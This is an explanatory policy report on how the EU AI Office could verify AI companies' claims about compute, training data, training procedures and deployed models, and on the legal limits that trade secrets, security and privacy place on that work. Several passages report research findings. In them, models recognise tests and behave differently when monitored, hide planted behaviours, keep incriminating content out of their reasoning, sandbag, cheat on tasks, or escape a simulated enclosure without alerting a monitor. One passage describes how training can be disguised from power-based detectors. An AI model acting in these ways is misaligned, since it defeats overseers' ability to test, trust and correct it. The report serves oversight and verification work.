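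The method gets harder as the bad examples get rarer. To have a 95% chance of drawing at least one, an evaluator needs to sample about 95 conversations if one in 32 is bad, but about three million documents if one in a million is, by the same calculation as for rare behaviours. In pretraining data, even that small a share could mean thousands of bad documents. Lamerton and Roger add that a determined attacker could prepare data that looks harmless to a monitor.

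In all of these experiments, the researchers planted the behaviour, usually by fine-tuning a finished model. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that this may leave a neater trace than a goal that emerged gradually during training. But most of these models were specifically trained to conceal the behaviour, and a model that cheats because of a carelessly designed reward might have had no such training. The success rates could therefore be higher or lower in the cases the Office will face.

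### Limits that remain with full access

Even if a company gives evaluators everything they ask for, three properties of current models make test results hard to interpret.

A model that refuses to answer questions on a chemistry test could have expert knowledge or none. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's biological capabilities, it counted refusals as successes to get a cautious upper limit. If a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and refuses 30, it scores 80%, and its real ability is somewhere between 50% and 80%. This method is sensible for deciding on safeguards, but the more often a model refuses, the less informative the result is. Testing a version that doesn't refuse would give a narrower range, although the public doesn't use that version.

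Leaving refusals out of a success rate can also mislead. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on research by UK AISI, describes a test of whether models could escape a weakly protected simulated enclosure without alerting a monitor. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off succeeded in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. But it refused to try in 64% of all runs, and AISI excluded those. Counting them lowers the success rate to about 16%. The 45% figure is the better measure of what the model can do, and the 16% figure is the better measure of what it tends to do.

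Models also recognise tests. OpenAI names this as a limitation of its results on Astra's behaviour, and warns that finding no failures in its tests does not prove the model is reliable elsewhere. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo Research found signs of test awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples when the model reasoned at length. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI found that models sometimes perform differently depending on whether someone is monitoring them, though a model that notices a test may also act as it would have anyway. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weak evidence that a model has no hidden goal, and access to the weights does not by itself make a test more realistic.

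Finally, visible reasoning is becoming less informative. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI published a finding under the title *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. By September, it had found that Astra could control its reasoning text better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. These results come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid detection. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra broke security and safety rules less often than Sol.

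In May, UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 interviews with experts to examine how oversight might deteriorate. The institute has since measured the change, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, reports that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening. Some are weakening faster than the researchers anticipated, according to the underlying technical paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

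One AISI test measures how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing down any working. Earlier models solved problems that would take a strong student about six minutes, while Astra solved problems that would take about 40. A model that can do this could also weigh a decision without leaving anything for an evaluator to read. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not measure how often this happens in normal use.

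The decline is not uniform. Forkast notes that, in OpenAI's tests, monitors that looked only at Astra's actions did better than they had with GPT-5.6 Sol. But a model's actions often don't show why it took them, and the reason matters most in a search for a hidden goal. OpenAI concludes that the field needs auditing techniques that go beyond reading the chain of thought.

If an evaluator finds nothing suspicious in a model's reasoning, there may be nothing to find, the model may no longer need to write down the relevant steps, or training may have rewarded reasoning that looked harmless. The scoring code would show whether the company had scored the reasoning text, and checkpoints from before and after that stage of training would show whether the text had changed.

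## Checking a company's account of how a model was trained

Scoring code and checkpoints are good evidence only if the company actually used them. A company could hand over a tidied-up script, or a dataset that it filtered after training. Before relying on a company's account, an official would want to confirm how much computing power went into the model, what data it was trained on, what procedure the company followed, and whether the model being evaluated is the one customers use. Confirming the computing power is mostly careful accounting, but confirming the procedure is still partly a research problem.

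### Computing power

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. This number is usually estimated as 6 × weights × training tokens. By that estimate, a model with 100 billion weights is below the threshold if it was trained on 15 trillion tokens (9 × 10^24 operations) and above it if it was trained on 20 trillion (1.2 × 10^25). An official can count the weights in the finished model file, but has to get the number of tokens from the company's records.

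Many of the largest models are sparse, meaning they use only some of their weights for each token, and the formula should include only those weights. A sparse model that uses 50 billion of its trillion weights for each token takes 6 × 10^24 operations to train on 20 trillion tokens. Putting the full trillion into the formula would give 1.2 × 10^26, which is 20 times too high.

The formula also omits the computing power that companies use to produce training text, which is now substantial. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* puts pretraining at 90–99% of total training compute when the EU drafted the Act, and explains that synthetic data and reasoning training have since made pretraining a weaker guide to the total. The annex to the European Commission's guidelines (2025) tells providers to count all the computing power that contributes to a model's capabilities.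 This includes generating private synthetic data, even samples that are later discarded. The annex excludes failed experiments, the training of reward models, and the training of a "parent" model whose outputs the new model learns from.

These details can decide whether a model crosses the threshold. Suppose the model with 9 × 10^24 operations then goes through reinforcement learning, where it generates five trillion tokens of attempts and trains on one trillion of them. Generating a token takes about two operations per weight and training on it takes six, so this stage adds 1.6 × 10^24 operations and brings the total to 1.06 × 10^25. If the company counted only the attempts it kept, it would report 9.8 × 10^24. The guidelines' rule on discarded samples is written for synthetic data. Attempts in reinforcement learning seem similar enough for the rule to apply, but a company could argue otherwise.

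Providers may also be off by up to 30% of the figure they report. A provider that reports 9 × 10^24 could have used 1.17 × 10^25 and still be within the margin. The Commission expects providers to document their method and assumptions, and an official should ask for that documentation whenever the reported figure is above about 7.7 × 10^24.

The guidelines let companies estimate the total from the hardware instead, using the number of chips, the hours they ran and the operations they performed per second. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* repeats one of the Commission's examples, a model that took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s and 6.5 × 10^23 operations. That is about 490 trillion operations per second for each chip, roughly half its advertised maximum. At the same rate, a run of 9 × 10^24 operations takes about 5.1 million chip-hours. If the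 company's cluster logs show nine million, the official has good reason to ask why, though the cause may be innocent, such as crashes or a slow network.

A cloud company's invoices would be better evidence than the model provider's own logs. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) notes that compute providers could verify usage without disclosing proprietary details. However, the Office can request the invoices only from the model provider, and a company with its own data centres has none. Invoices also cover compute used for experiments, which doesn't count towards the total, so a company that wanted to stay under the threshold could label part of a real training run as a failed experiment.

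Outsiders without any of these records can badly misjudge how much compute a model took to train. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that public estimates of his company's training compute had typically been too high, and that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If he is right, a model's abilities are not a reliable measure of its training compute. According to a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the company has clarified that its figure includes post-training. But 10^26 is ten times the EU's threshold, so Kaplan's statement doesn't establish which Claude models are above the threshold.

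Some researchers are trying to detect training without the company's records. When thousands of chips train one model, they compute and exchange results in step, which gives the data centre's power use a rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tracked this rhythm in simulated power data and detected at least 96% of training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. They tried eight ways to disguise training, and the only one that worked was making very large changes in the amount of work from one training step to the next. This hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method still detected at least 87% of such runs. In small-scale training, the disguised runs also needed 93% to 267% more computing power to reach the same result.

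In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded a real chip's electricity supply for 23.4 hours. A monitor that had learned from a recording of permitted work flagged at least 99.9% of the stretches of forbidden training, including disguised ones. But if the operator secretly trains a model during the recording the monitor learns from, the monitor can treat training as normal from then on and never flag it.

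These meters show that a cluster is training something, but not which model or on what data, and they can't detect undeclared clusters. Rahman (2026) points out in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that companies can increasingly spread a large training run over scattered hardware. The AI Act also gives the Office no explicit power to install meters, so the research is more relevant to a future treaty.

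### Training data

Officials can directly check what a model learned from by looking through its training dataset. To prevent the company from choosing flattering samples, they can have it number every file and submit a hash of each, then pick numbers at random to decide which files to inspect.

When officials know which text they are looking for, they can have all the training data searched for it instead of checking a sample. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) searched more than nine terabytes of training data for OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, to find any passage of at least 40 words that also appeared in their own test documents. A company could run the same kind of search for a known set of nerve-agent instructions while officials watched, although the search would miss paraphrases.

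Outsiders who lack the dataset can try membership inference, which means working out from a model's outputs whether a particular text was in its training data. Training on a text raises the probability the model assigns to it. But that probability also depends on how predictable the text is, so testers compare it with the probability from a reference model that wasn't trained on the text.

Many early results were misleading because researchers compared old texts, which the model had seen, with new ones, which it had not. A program could often tell the two groups apart by style or subject without using the model. To avoid this problem, Banaei and colleagues prepared 7,814 pairs of similar documents and randomly chose one from each pair to include in the training data. They then repeated a late stage of training for a version of OLMo 2 with one billion weights, using 50 billion tokens and starting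 from the institute's own checkpoint. Their reference was the institute's original run, which otherwise used the same data in the same order.

Training once on a document made its tokens about 2% more probable on average, which was too little to identify most documents. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the documents outside the training data, the basic test identified 3.8% of the documents in it. The best variant, which used a separate threshold for each type of document, identified 31.4%. Both tests relied on a perfect reference model, which no real investigator would have. Tests without any reference model were barely better than guessing.

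Suppose a publisher runs the basic test on 1,000 articles, 100 of which were in the training data. The test would correctly flag about four of those 100 and wrongly flag nine of the other 900. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) objects to reporting errors as an average rate, because a low average does not guarantee a correct result for any individual text. It proposes controlling the share of flagged texts that were wrongly identified, which is about 70% in this example.

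The tests work much better on collections. With 13 matched pairs, Banaei and colleagues had an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection, at a 5% risk of a false alarm. They needed 87 pairs when they used the checkpoint from before the final stage as the reference. The larger number is probably more relevant to the Office, which could ask a company for an earlier checkpoint but could hardly retrain the model. A newspaper would also need comparable articles that the model had definitely not seen, such as unpublished ones.

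The test also works better when a document is repeated in the training data. It detected most individual scientific papers once the model had been trained on them somewhere between four and eight times.

In the experiment, scientific papers that the researchers never put into the training data also became about 4% more probable, because the model had trained on similar papers. This change was bigger than the one caused by training on a particular paper. A tester without matched pairs could easily mistake the effect of training on other physics papers for proof that a model had trained on one physicist's work.

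OLMo 2 is small compared with commercial models. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the signal from a single text gets weaker when developers train larger models on more data with fewer repetitions.

If a company says it removed nerve-agent instructions from its training data, a test that misses most single documents can't support that claim, because it could miss any instructions that remain. Officials would need the dataset, the filter's code and its logs. They could write test documents, run the filter on them and see what gets through. They would still have to establish that the company trained the model on the filtered dataset rather than the raw one.

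### The training procedure

Training is a long series of calculations, so an evaluator with the right records can repeat part of it. They start from one checkpoint, train the model on the data the company recorded for the next stretch, and check whether the result matches the next checkpoint.

Banaei and colleagues could repeat a stage of OLMo 2's training because the Allen Institute had published everything this requires: the checkpoint, the data and its order, the settings, and the state of the optimiser (the running averages that the training program uses to decide how far to adjust each weight). The stage took roughly 3 × 10^20 operations, about one forty-thousandth of a run that uses 1.2 × 10^25 operations.

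Evaluators can't repeat a whole run of that size, but they could repeat 2% of it on 1,000 H100 chips in just under six days. Suppose the company divides the run into 1,000 stretches and the evaluators repeat 20 chosen at random. If the company misreported 100 stretches, the evaluators have about an 88% chance of repeating at least one of them. If it misreported only one, the chance is 2%, and a single stretch could easily contain a few thousand documents that teach a model to favour a politician.

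The results never match exactly, because chips that work in parallel round their sums in slightly different ways. Evaluators therefore have to tolerate small differences, and a dishonest company can try to exploit that tolerance.

In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia and colleagues proposed a formal scheme for checking training by re-running parts of it. They mainly wanted to settle disputes over who owned a model, since the real developer would have the intermediate checkpoints and a thief would not. Zhang and colleagues showed in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2022) that a thief could forge these checkpoints. Starting from the finished weights, they made up intermediate checkpoints, then altered the training examples slightly until each step appeared to lead to the next. This took much less computation than real training.

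*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) adapts an earlier idea, proof of learning, for regulators and calls the result proof of training data. The company commits in advance to its random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices, so that it can't pick a convenient order for the data afterwards. The evaluator also tests each checkpoint on the data it has supposedly just seen, because a model temporarily fits recent data unusually well. These checks caught every attack then known from research on proof of learning, but someone may invent a new one that they miss.

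The OLMo 2 results support testing checkpoints soon after the model trains on the data in question. Documents from the start of the repeated stage had lost at least 79% of their peak measured effect by the end of that stage. An evaluator who has only the finished model therefore has a much smaller effect to detect.

Reinforcement learning is harder to repeat because the model's attempts are partly random and may involve outside tools. But if the company saved the attempts, evaluators can run the scoring code on them again, which takes little compute. In the earlier example, the reward was *R* = *T* + *a* × *P*, where *T* is the test result, *P* the preference score and *a* the weight given to preferences. If a logged attempt has a *T* of 0, a *P* of 0.8 and an *R* of 2.4, then *a* was 3 at that moment, and evaluators can check the rest of the log to see whether it changed. The company could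 falsify the log, but the next checkpoint should then differ from what the recorded rewards would have produced.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes a way to make records harder to rewrite later. The company signs statements about its data, code, software, settings, chips and logs, and ties them to a hash of the finished model file. An official can then be sure who made each statement and which file it concerns, but not whether the statement is true.

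### Cryptographic and hardware proofs

Re-running the training requires the company to show evaluators its data and weights. A zero-knowledge proof could avoid this, because it lets someone prove that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing its inputs. A company could in principle prove that training on a particular dataset produced a particular set of weights, while keeping both secret.

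Proving a full training run is still far too slow. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system, Kaizen, which takes about 15 minutes per training step for an older type of image-recognition network. At that rate, proving the 23,852 steps in the repeated stage of OLMo 2 would take more than eight months, and a training step for a language model involves far more arithmetic than one for that network.

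*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reduces the computation needed for a proof by covering only adapters, small sets of extra weights that a developer trains while leaving the main model unchanged. Proving one training step took 17 to 31 seconds, depending on the adapter's size, so 10,000 steps would take about two to four days. A laptop could check the final proof in under a fifth of a second. This is practical for a start-up that adapts someone else's model, but the developers of the largest models usually change all the weights.

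Liang and colleagues prove a model's test score instead of its training, which lets them demonstrate their method on larger models, up to 13 billion weights. The company first commits to its weights with a cryptographic code that it can't later match to different weights. The auditor then chooses the test texts, and the company proves what score the committed weights get on them. Producing the proof for the main operations in a 13-billion-weight model, on 512 tokens, took 131 seconds, and checking it took less than half a second.

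Because the company can't change the weights after seeing the texts, it can't train the model to do well on them. But the proof would be equally valid for a model trained on stolen data, so the method is better suited to checking test results than to checking how a model was trained, despite the words "proof of training" in the paper's title. For example, it could certify a model's pretraining loss, the average next-token penalty, which Kaplan has published for Anthropic's models. The largest commercial models also have many times more than 13 billion weights.

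Hardware could record training as it happens. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) surveys several proposals, including FlexHEG, a design that places an extra processor next to the AI chips in a tamper-proof enclosure. This processor would count operations and record hashes of the training data. If it accounted for all of a cluster's computing power, the company could also prove that it had not, for example, trained on a forbidden dataset. Companies would first have to install the hardware, and its designers would have to persuade both the company and the regulator to trust it.

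*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) tries to avoid the problem of trust by recording the data that enters and leaves a cluster. It does not address hidden clusters. Neither approach can produce a record for a model that a company has already trained.

### Whether customers use the same model

A company could give evaluators a more cautious model than the one it sells. The two probably differ more often for innocent reasons, since companies compress models to save money, update them frequently and send easy questions to smaller ones.

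Evaluators can use a hash to check that the model files they test are the same ones the company uses to serve customers. They compute the hash of the weights they test, and later compute it again on the servers that answer customers. They can do this because the European Commission may request access to the infrastructure that hosts a model. Matching hashes show that the files are the same, but a mismatch shows very little, because rounding a single weight changes the hash as completely as replacing the whole model. A company that offers a model in several compressed forms therefore needs a separate hash for each.

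The file on a server may also not be the one that produced a given answer. Liang and colleagues mention two zero-knowledge systems, zkLLM and zkGPT, that can prove an answer came from a committed set of weights. Evaluators might use them for spot checks, but a company could hardly produce a proof for every answer it sends to millions of users.

Evaluators can also compare outputs statistically. Suppose the model they tested cheats on 30% of impossible programming tasks and the public version cheats on 35%. They would need about 1,400 runs of each model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

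Comparing whole texts is more efficient than comparing one rate. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed a test that typically detected a change to a model 77% of the time, using about ten samples per prompt. They applied it to 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and the outputs of 11 did not match those of Meta's published weights. This shows that a customer can get a different model from the one advertised. It doesn't show that developers swap their own models, because the services were mostly run by companies other than Meta.

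A comparison of outputs will miss a difference that appears only in rare circumstances. Filters and standing instructions can also change the answers even when the weights are identical. If the company recognises the evaluators' accounts, it could send their questions to the approved version, so the evaluators should collect the public version's answers through ordinary paid accounts that nobody can trace to the Commission.

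### Keeping the records

Most of these checks depend on files that the company has to save during training. If it deletes the random seeds or the model's attempts from reinforcement learning, nobody can reconstruct them from the finished weights.

| Record | What evaluators can do with it | Does the provider have to keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| Compute estimate and its assumptions | Redo the calculation | The Commission expects it |
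| Description of the data and filters | Decide what to ask for | Yes |
| The datasets themselves | Search them for known texts | No explicit duty |
| Data order, seeds and settings | Repeat part of the training | No explicit duty |
| Checkpoints with the optimiser's state | Repeat part of the training, compare stages | No explicit duty |
| Attempts and scores from reinforcement learning | Run the scoring code again | No explicit duty |
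| Hash of the released weights | Confirm the model's identity | Signatories of the Code record some evidence of identity |

The EU's rules on models mostly require companies to keep descriptions of their models. Signatories of the Code keep their documentation for ten years, but a company could meet that commitment and still delete every checkpoint the week after release. For models released before August 2025, the European Commission accepts that some information about training data may be unavailable or disproportionately hard to retrieve. The provider must disclose and justify the gap in its copyright policy and its public summary.

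Storing checkpoints costs little compared with training, so cost is not a convincing reason to delete them. For a model with 100 billion weights, one checkpoint with the optimiser's state takes about 1.4 terabytes. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte a month, storing a thousand of them costs $28,000 a month. Renting the chips for a training run of 1.2 × 10^25 operations, at an assumed $2 per chip per hour, costs about $14 million. Security is a better reason, since each checkpoint is another copy of the model that someone could steal. Raw datasets are larger and may contain personal data that privacy law requires the company to delete.

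An easier first step would be for companies to send the Office hashes of their checkpoints, datasets and logs during training. The hashes would reveal nothing about the contents and take up almost no space. If the Office later requested a file, it could use the hash to confirm that the company hadn't altered the file since. The company could still have deleted the file, or falsified it before computing the hash.

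The French organisation CeSIA, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and two members of the European Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, also supported the November 2026 open letter on verifying companies' claims, according to Uuk. The letter's two examples, computing power and test results, are realistic. The Office can repeat a company's tests if it has similar access to the model, and it can compare a compute estimate with the cluster's logs. Both checks require engineers, and repeating the tests also requires a lot of computing time. The Office can't check the estimate this way if the company no longer has the logs, so a legal duty to keep training records might help as much as a larger staff.

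## Trade secrets, model security and the company's rights

A company's scoring code, datasets and checkpoints would let the Office check how it trained a model, but they would also be useful to its competitors. A company that receives an access decision may therefore object that the Commission is asking for its secrets. Under EU law, this objection can change where officials work, what they may copy and who sees the results, but it rarely justifies refusing access.

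### Can a company refuse access to protect its secrets?

The EU's Trade Secrets Directive protects information that is not generally known in the trade, has commercial value because it is secret, and has an owner who takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The weights of a proprietary model and most scoring code fit this definition. If an engineer takes the code to a rival, the company can sue. But the directive treats acquiring a secret as lawful where EU law requires or allows it, so a company cannot use the directive as a defence against a valid access decision.

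The AI Act implies that officials will see trade secrets. *Article 78*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the Commission and everyone else involved in applying the Act to protect confidential business information and trade secrets, "including source code". That requirement would make little sense if companies could withhold their source code from officials. The exceptions are cases where the EU Trade Secrets Directive permits disclosure, such as when a whistleblower reveals wrongdoing in the public interest.

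Margoni and King (2026) explain in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* that sensitive information goes to narrower audiences under a duty of confidentiality. The public gets a summary of the training content, while the Office can get the scoring code.

Commission officials also have a duty of secrecy under Article 339 of the EU Treaty, even after they leave their jobs. The European Commission's procedural rules extend this duty to the independent experts it appoints. The experts must also commit to maintaining appropriate security protocols, and the Commission can end an appointment if an expert fails to protect business secrets. These duties deter deliberate leaks, but they provide no way to recover stolen files.

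Article 78 also limits authorities' requests to data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing the risk of AI systems and for exercising their powers, according to activeMind.legal's copy of the text. The first purpose concerns systems, but the second seems broad enough to cover requests about models.

A company's best legal argument is therefore proportionality. EU courts ask whether a measure suits its purpose, whether a less burdensome one would work as well, and whether the burden is excessive. If the Commission wanted a copy of a model's weights in Brussels to test whether fine-tuning restores the model's knowledge of nerve agents, the company could fairly easily show that the experts can do the same work on its own servers. Showing that ordinary queries are enough would be much harder, because the experts can't fine-tune a model through a chat window. Pointing out that the weights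 are worth billions would not settle either question.

Such a challenge can limit how the Commission examines documents, as a competition case shows. In 2020, Facebook objected that a Commission request would cover documents containing sensitive personal information about its staff. Facebook still had to produce those documents, but the President of the EU's General Court ordered the Commission to put them in a virtual data room, where a small number of officials would examine them with Facebook's lawyers present.

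Companies can also claim that too much information is secret. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warns that such claims can impede the Act's transparency duties for high-risk systems, and the same could happen with general-purpose models. Once the Commission has opened proceedings, it can require a company to justify its claims document by document and supply a version with the secrets blacked out. If the company doesn't, the Commission may treat the documents as not confidential.

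### The security objection

The Commission published a draft of its procedural rules in March 2026 and invited comments until 9 April, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). Two industry associations argued that the draft would make models easier to steal.

BSA (2026), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, wanted the Commission to delete access to weights, source code and everything else employees can reach. It cited a RAND report that catalogued 38 distinct ways to steal a company's weights. A second copy at an expert's laboratory gives thieves another target. Even if the weights never leave the company, a thief who steals an expert's password gets the expert's access. BSA also feared that governments with weaker security or less respect for the law would demand the same access.

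The draft let the Commission order a company to "disable and remove" logging that could track the Commission's access. CCIA Europe (2026), which represents computer, communications and internet companies, replied that Article 55 requires companies to secure their most capable models, and that this requires logs. BSA added that without logs, a company could not check whether officials had used their access only for the stated purpose.

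Civil society supported both powers. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written for the Future of Life Institute, Uuk (2026) argued that a company able to watch the Commission's tests could adapt its model to them. He also pointed to the limits of voluntary access. When METR tested OpenAI's o3 model in 2025, it reported that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging", meaning it could have missed the model deliberately underperforming. Uuk asked, without success, for a duty to publish summaries of the findings with trade secrets removed.

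| Issue | Draft, March 2026 | What industry asked for | Final rules, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and employee-level access | Allowed | Delete both | Allowed |
| Changing the system's state during tests | Allowed | Inspection only | Allowed |
| Logging | Company may have to disable and remove it | Delete the power | Company may have to disable it, as far as the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality require |
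| Objecting to an expert | No procedure | A formal right | Company may submit reasoned observations |
| Time to answer preliminary findings | At least 14 days | At least four weeks | At least 21 days |
| Oral hearing | None | A right to request one | None |

The companies have a good case against extra copies of the weights but a weaker one against access, because the rules don't require the weights to leave the developer's premises. BSA itself suggested secure environments that keep the weights in the developer's custody, and the final rules permit this. It also proposed a logging protocol agreed by both sides, which could cover data transfers but not the evaluators' questions.

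### On the company's premises or by remote connection

Evaluators also have secrets to protect, such as their test questions. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, compare the problem to the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars recognised the official emissions test and ran more cleanly during it. An AI company would not need software to detect a test, because it usually knows when one is taking place and controls the model throughout. Some companies promise not to keep evaluators' queries, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that anyone can verify this. For that reason, the organisers of the reasoning test ARC-AGI gave OpenAI's o3 only a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private one.

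The simplest way to protect the weights is for evaluators to work at the company. They use its computers, disconnected from the internet, and load their own tools once the company has scanned them. They can then read activations, fine-tune the model and search training records, and they leave with only the results that the company has checked for secrets. An engineer may also be nearby to answer questions. But the company owns the computers and can record everything the evaluators do. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs* (Martino Lena, 2026) mentions a Hungarian proposal to place EU safety teams inside the leading companies. The Office has no power to enter a model company's premises for this, so it would need the company's cooperation.

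With a remote connection, the evaluators stay in Brussels while their programs run on the company's servers, and a gateway limits how much data comes out. A model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 200 gigabytes, so copying the weights through a gateway that allows one gigabyte a day would take 200 days. The same limit hardly affects ordinary testing, since 1,000 answers of 2,000 tokens each per hour come to about 0.2 gigabytes a day.

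Activations are much larger. If the model has 80 layers with 10,000 numbers in each, a single 2,000-token answer produces 3.2 gigabytes of them. The evaluators would have to run their probes on the company's servers and leave with only the scores. The gateway protects the weights, but the company can still read the evaluators' questions unless it has disabled the relevant logs.

A stricter version lets evaluators analyse data that they never see. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a 2023 pilot at the French video site Dailymotion. The company put its recommendation data on a secure server and gave outside researchers fake data for writing their code. It then reviewed the code and let it run on the real data, but it could reject any question. The researchers found that the site's algorithm did not disproportionately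 promote suggestive videos. The Office could examine training data in the same way, but a company under investigation should not have the power to reject questions.

### Secure hardware

An enclave can hide each side's secrets from the other. It is a protected part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts, so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The chip can also issue an attestation, a signed hash of the software loaded in the enclave. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how a company and an evaluator can use one:

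1. One side rents a computer with an enclave. It can switch the enclave off, but has no other special privileges.
2. Both sides request an attestation and check that the enclave is running the software they agreed on.
3. The company uploads its weights and the code that runs them. The evaluator uploads its questions and test code.
4. Each side reviews the other's code. Either can black out secret passages if a program confirms that they use only approved functions, none of which can send data out.
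5. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test and releases the result to whoever they chose. They then shut it down.

The evaluators could ask detailed, classified questions about nerve agents without revealing them to the company, and the company would not have to show the evaluators the model's weights. The method works best with a fixed list of questions, because investigators who follow up each clue would need new code and a new approval each time.

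In 2024, UK AISI, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined tried out an early form of this set-up. They tested GPT-2, which was already public, on a five-row sample of a public biology dataset. Once everything was in place, the test took less than two hours. Anthropic could read UK AISI's code but not its data.

Trask and colleagues then used real secrets, putting Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite into an enclave with questions from a safety test by the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had ever processed these questions, which covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The nonprofit AVERI encrypted the questions and judged the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own private questions.

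The pilot showed that a company and outside evaluators could agree to such a test, but its guarantees were incomplete. AVERI accepted that it could not fully inspect the proprietary components Google's code relied on. Outsiders could not rebuild the operating system to confirm what it contained. Google also owned the cloud service and helped to verify the attestation, so AVERI had to trust Google while trying to hide its questions from it. If the Commission evaluated a Google model, it could rent the enclave from another cloud company, but Google would then have to send its encrypted weights to a competitor's data centre.

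Users of an enclave also have to trust the company that made the chip. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) explains that an attestation proves which code the enclave loaded, but not that the code is correct. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks from 2025 that extract secrets through a device inserted between a computer and its memory modules. Guards at a data centre make these attacks harder, but they are less reassuring when they work for the company under examination.

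### What the protection costs

The pilot paper gives the computing overhead of an enclave as under 5%, but this figure comes from a 2023 Nvidia post, not the pilot itself. Independent measurements vary widely.

In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues ran a compressed model with eight billion weights in an enclave on ordinary processors. Running it cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on similar processors without the enclave and $0.12 on a graphics chip. Their design also creates a public record of each test result that includes a hash of the model. Customers could use this record to check that an answer came from the model that passed the test.

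Newer graphics chips have this protection built in. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, measured its performance on a single chip with two models. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, used up to eight chips of the next generation. Both work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in the technology.

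| Measured by | Set-up | Effect of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Schnabl and colleagues | Ordinary processors | 2.2 times the cost of the same processors, 48 times that of a graphics chip |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 chip | 15% and 17% fewer tokens per second, answers 21% and 27% slower |
| Asad and Grunseid | One to eight B200 chips, well configured | 1–3% lower output |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 chips, standard software | 30–40% lower output |
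| Asad and Grunseid | Training on eight B200 chips | 10–13% lower speed |

Wang and colleagues report the loss of speed as 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide the difference by the slower speed. At a loss of 17%, a test of 30,000 runs that normally takes 30 hours would take about 36, which a company could hardly call an unreasonable burden.

Model size is a bigger problem. The pilot used one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and a model with a trillion weights needs at least 13 such chips even at one byte per weight. Trask and colleagues still have to extend their method to many machines. They found that legal agreements and code review now delay these evaluations more than computing costs do.

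Keeping a test secret from a company also prevents the company from helping to improve it. Bucknall and colleagues quote Anthropic's account of an early test by METR, then called ARC. After reading the final report, Anthropic realised that it could have helped the testers find worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach.

### Personal data and copyrighted works

Training data can include names, medical details and people's conversations with a chatbot. The General Data Protection Regulation lets a company show this data to the Office when it has a legal obligation to do so, and a valid request under the AI Act creates one. A parallel regulation lets the Commission handle personal data for its official tasks. Both laws limit the data to what the task requires, so an official checking a nerve-agent filter should search for chemistry documents and not read users' medical questions.

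Removing names from a dataset protects people's privacy but can also ruin an investigation. If someone had trained a model to favour a particular politician, officials could no longer see this in the data. The company could instead let officials ask only whether a given text is in the dataset. Bucknall and colleagues note that this may be enough to check for a copyrighted work, but not for an open-ended search for harmful content. For such searches, officials could read the original data on the company's servers and take away only the relevant passages.

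Copyright is a weaker objection. A full training dataset contains copies of millions of works, and sending it to the AI Office would create another copy of each. But EU law allows member states to permit copying for administrative proceedings, and officials who inspect the data where it is stored need to copy very little.

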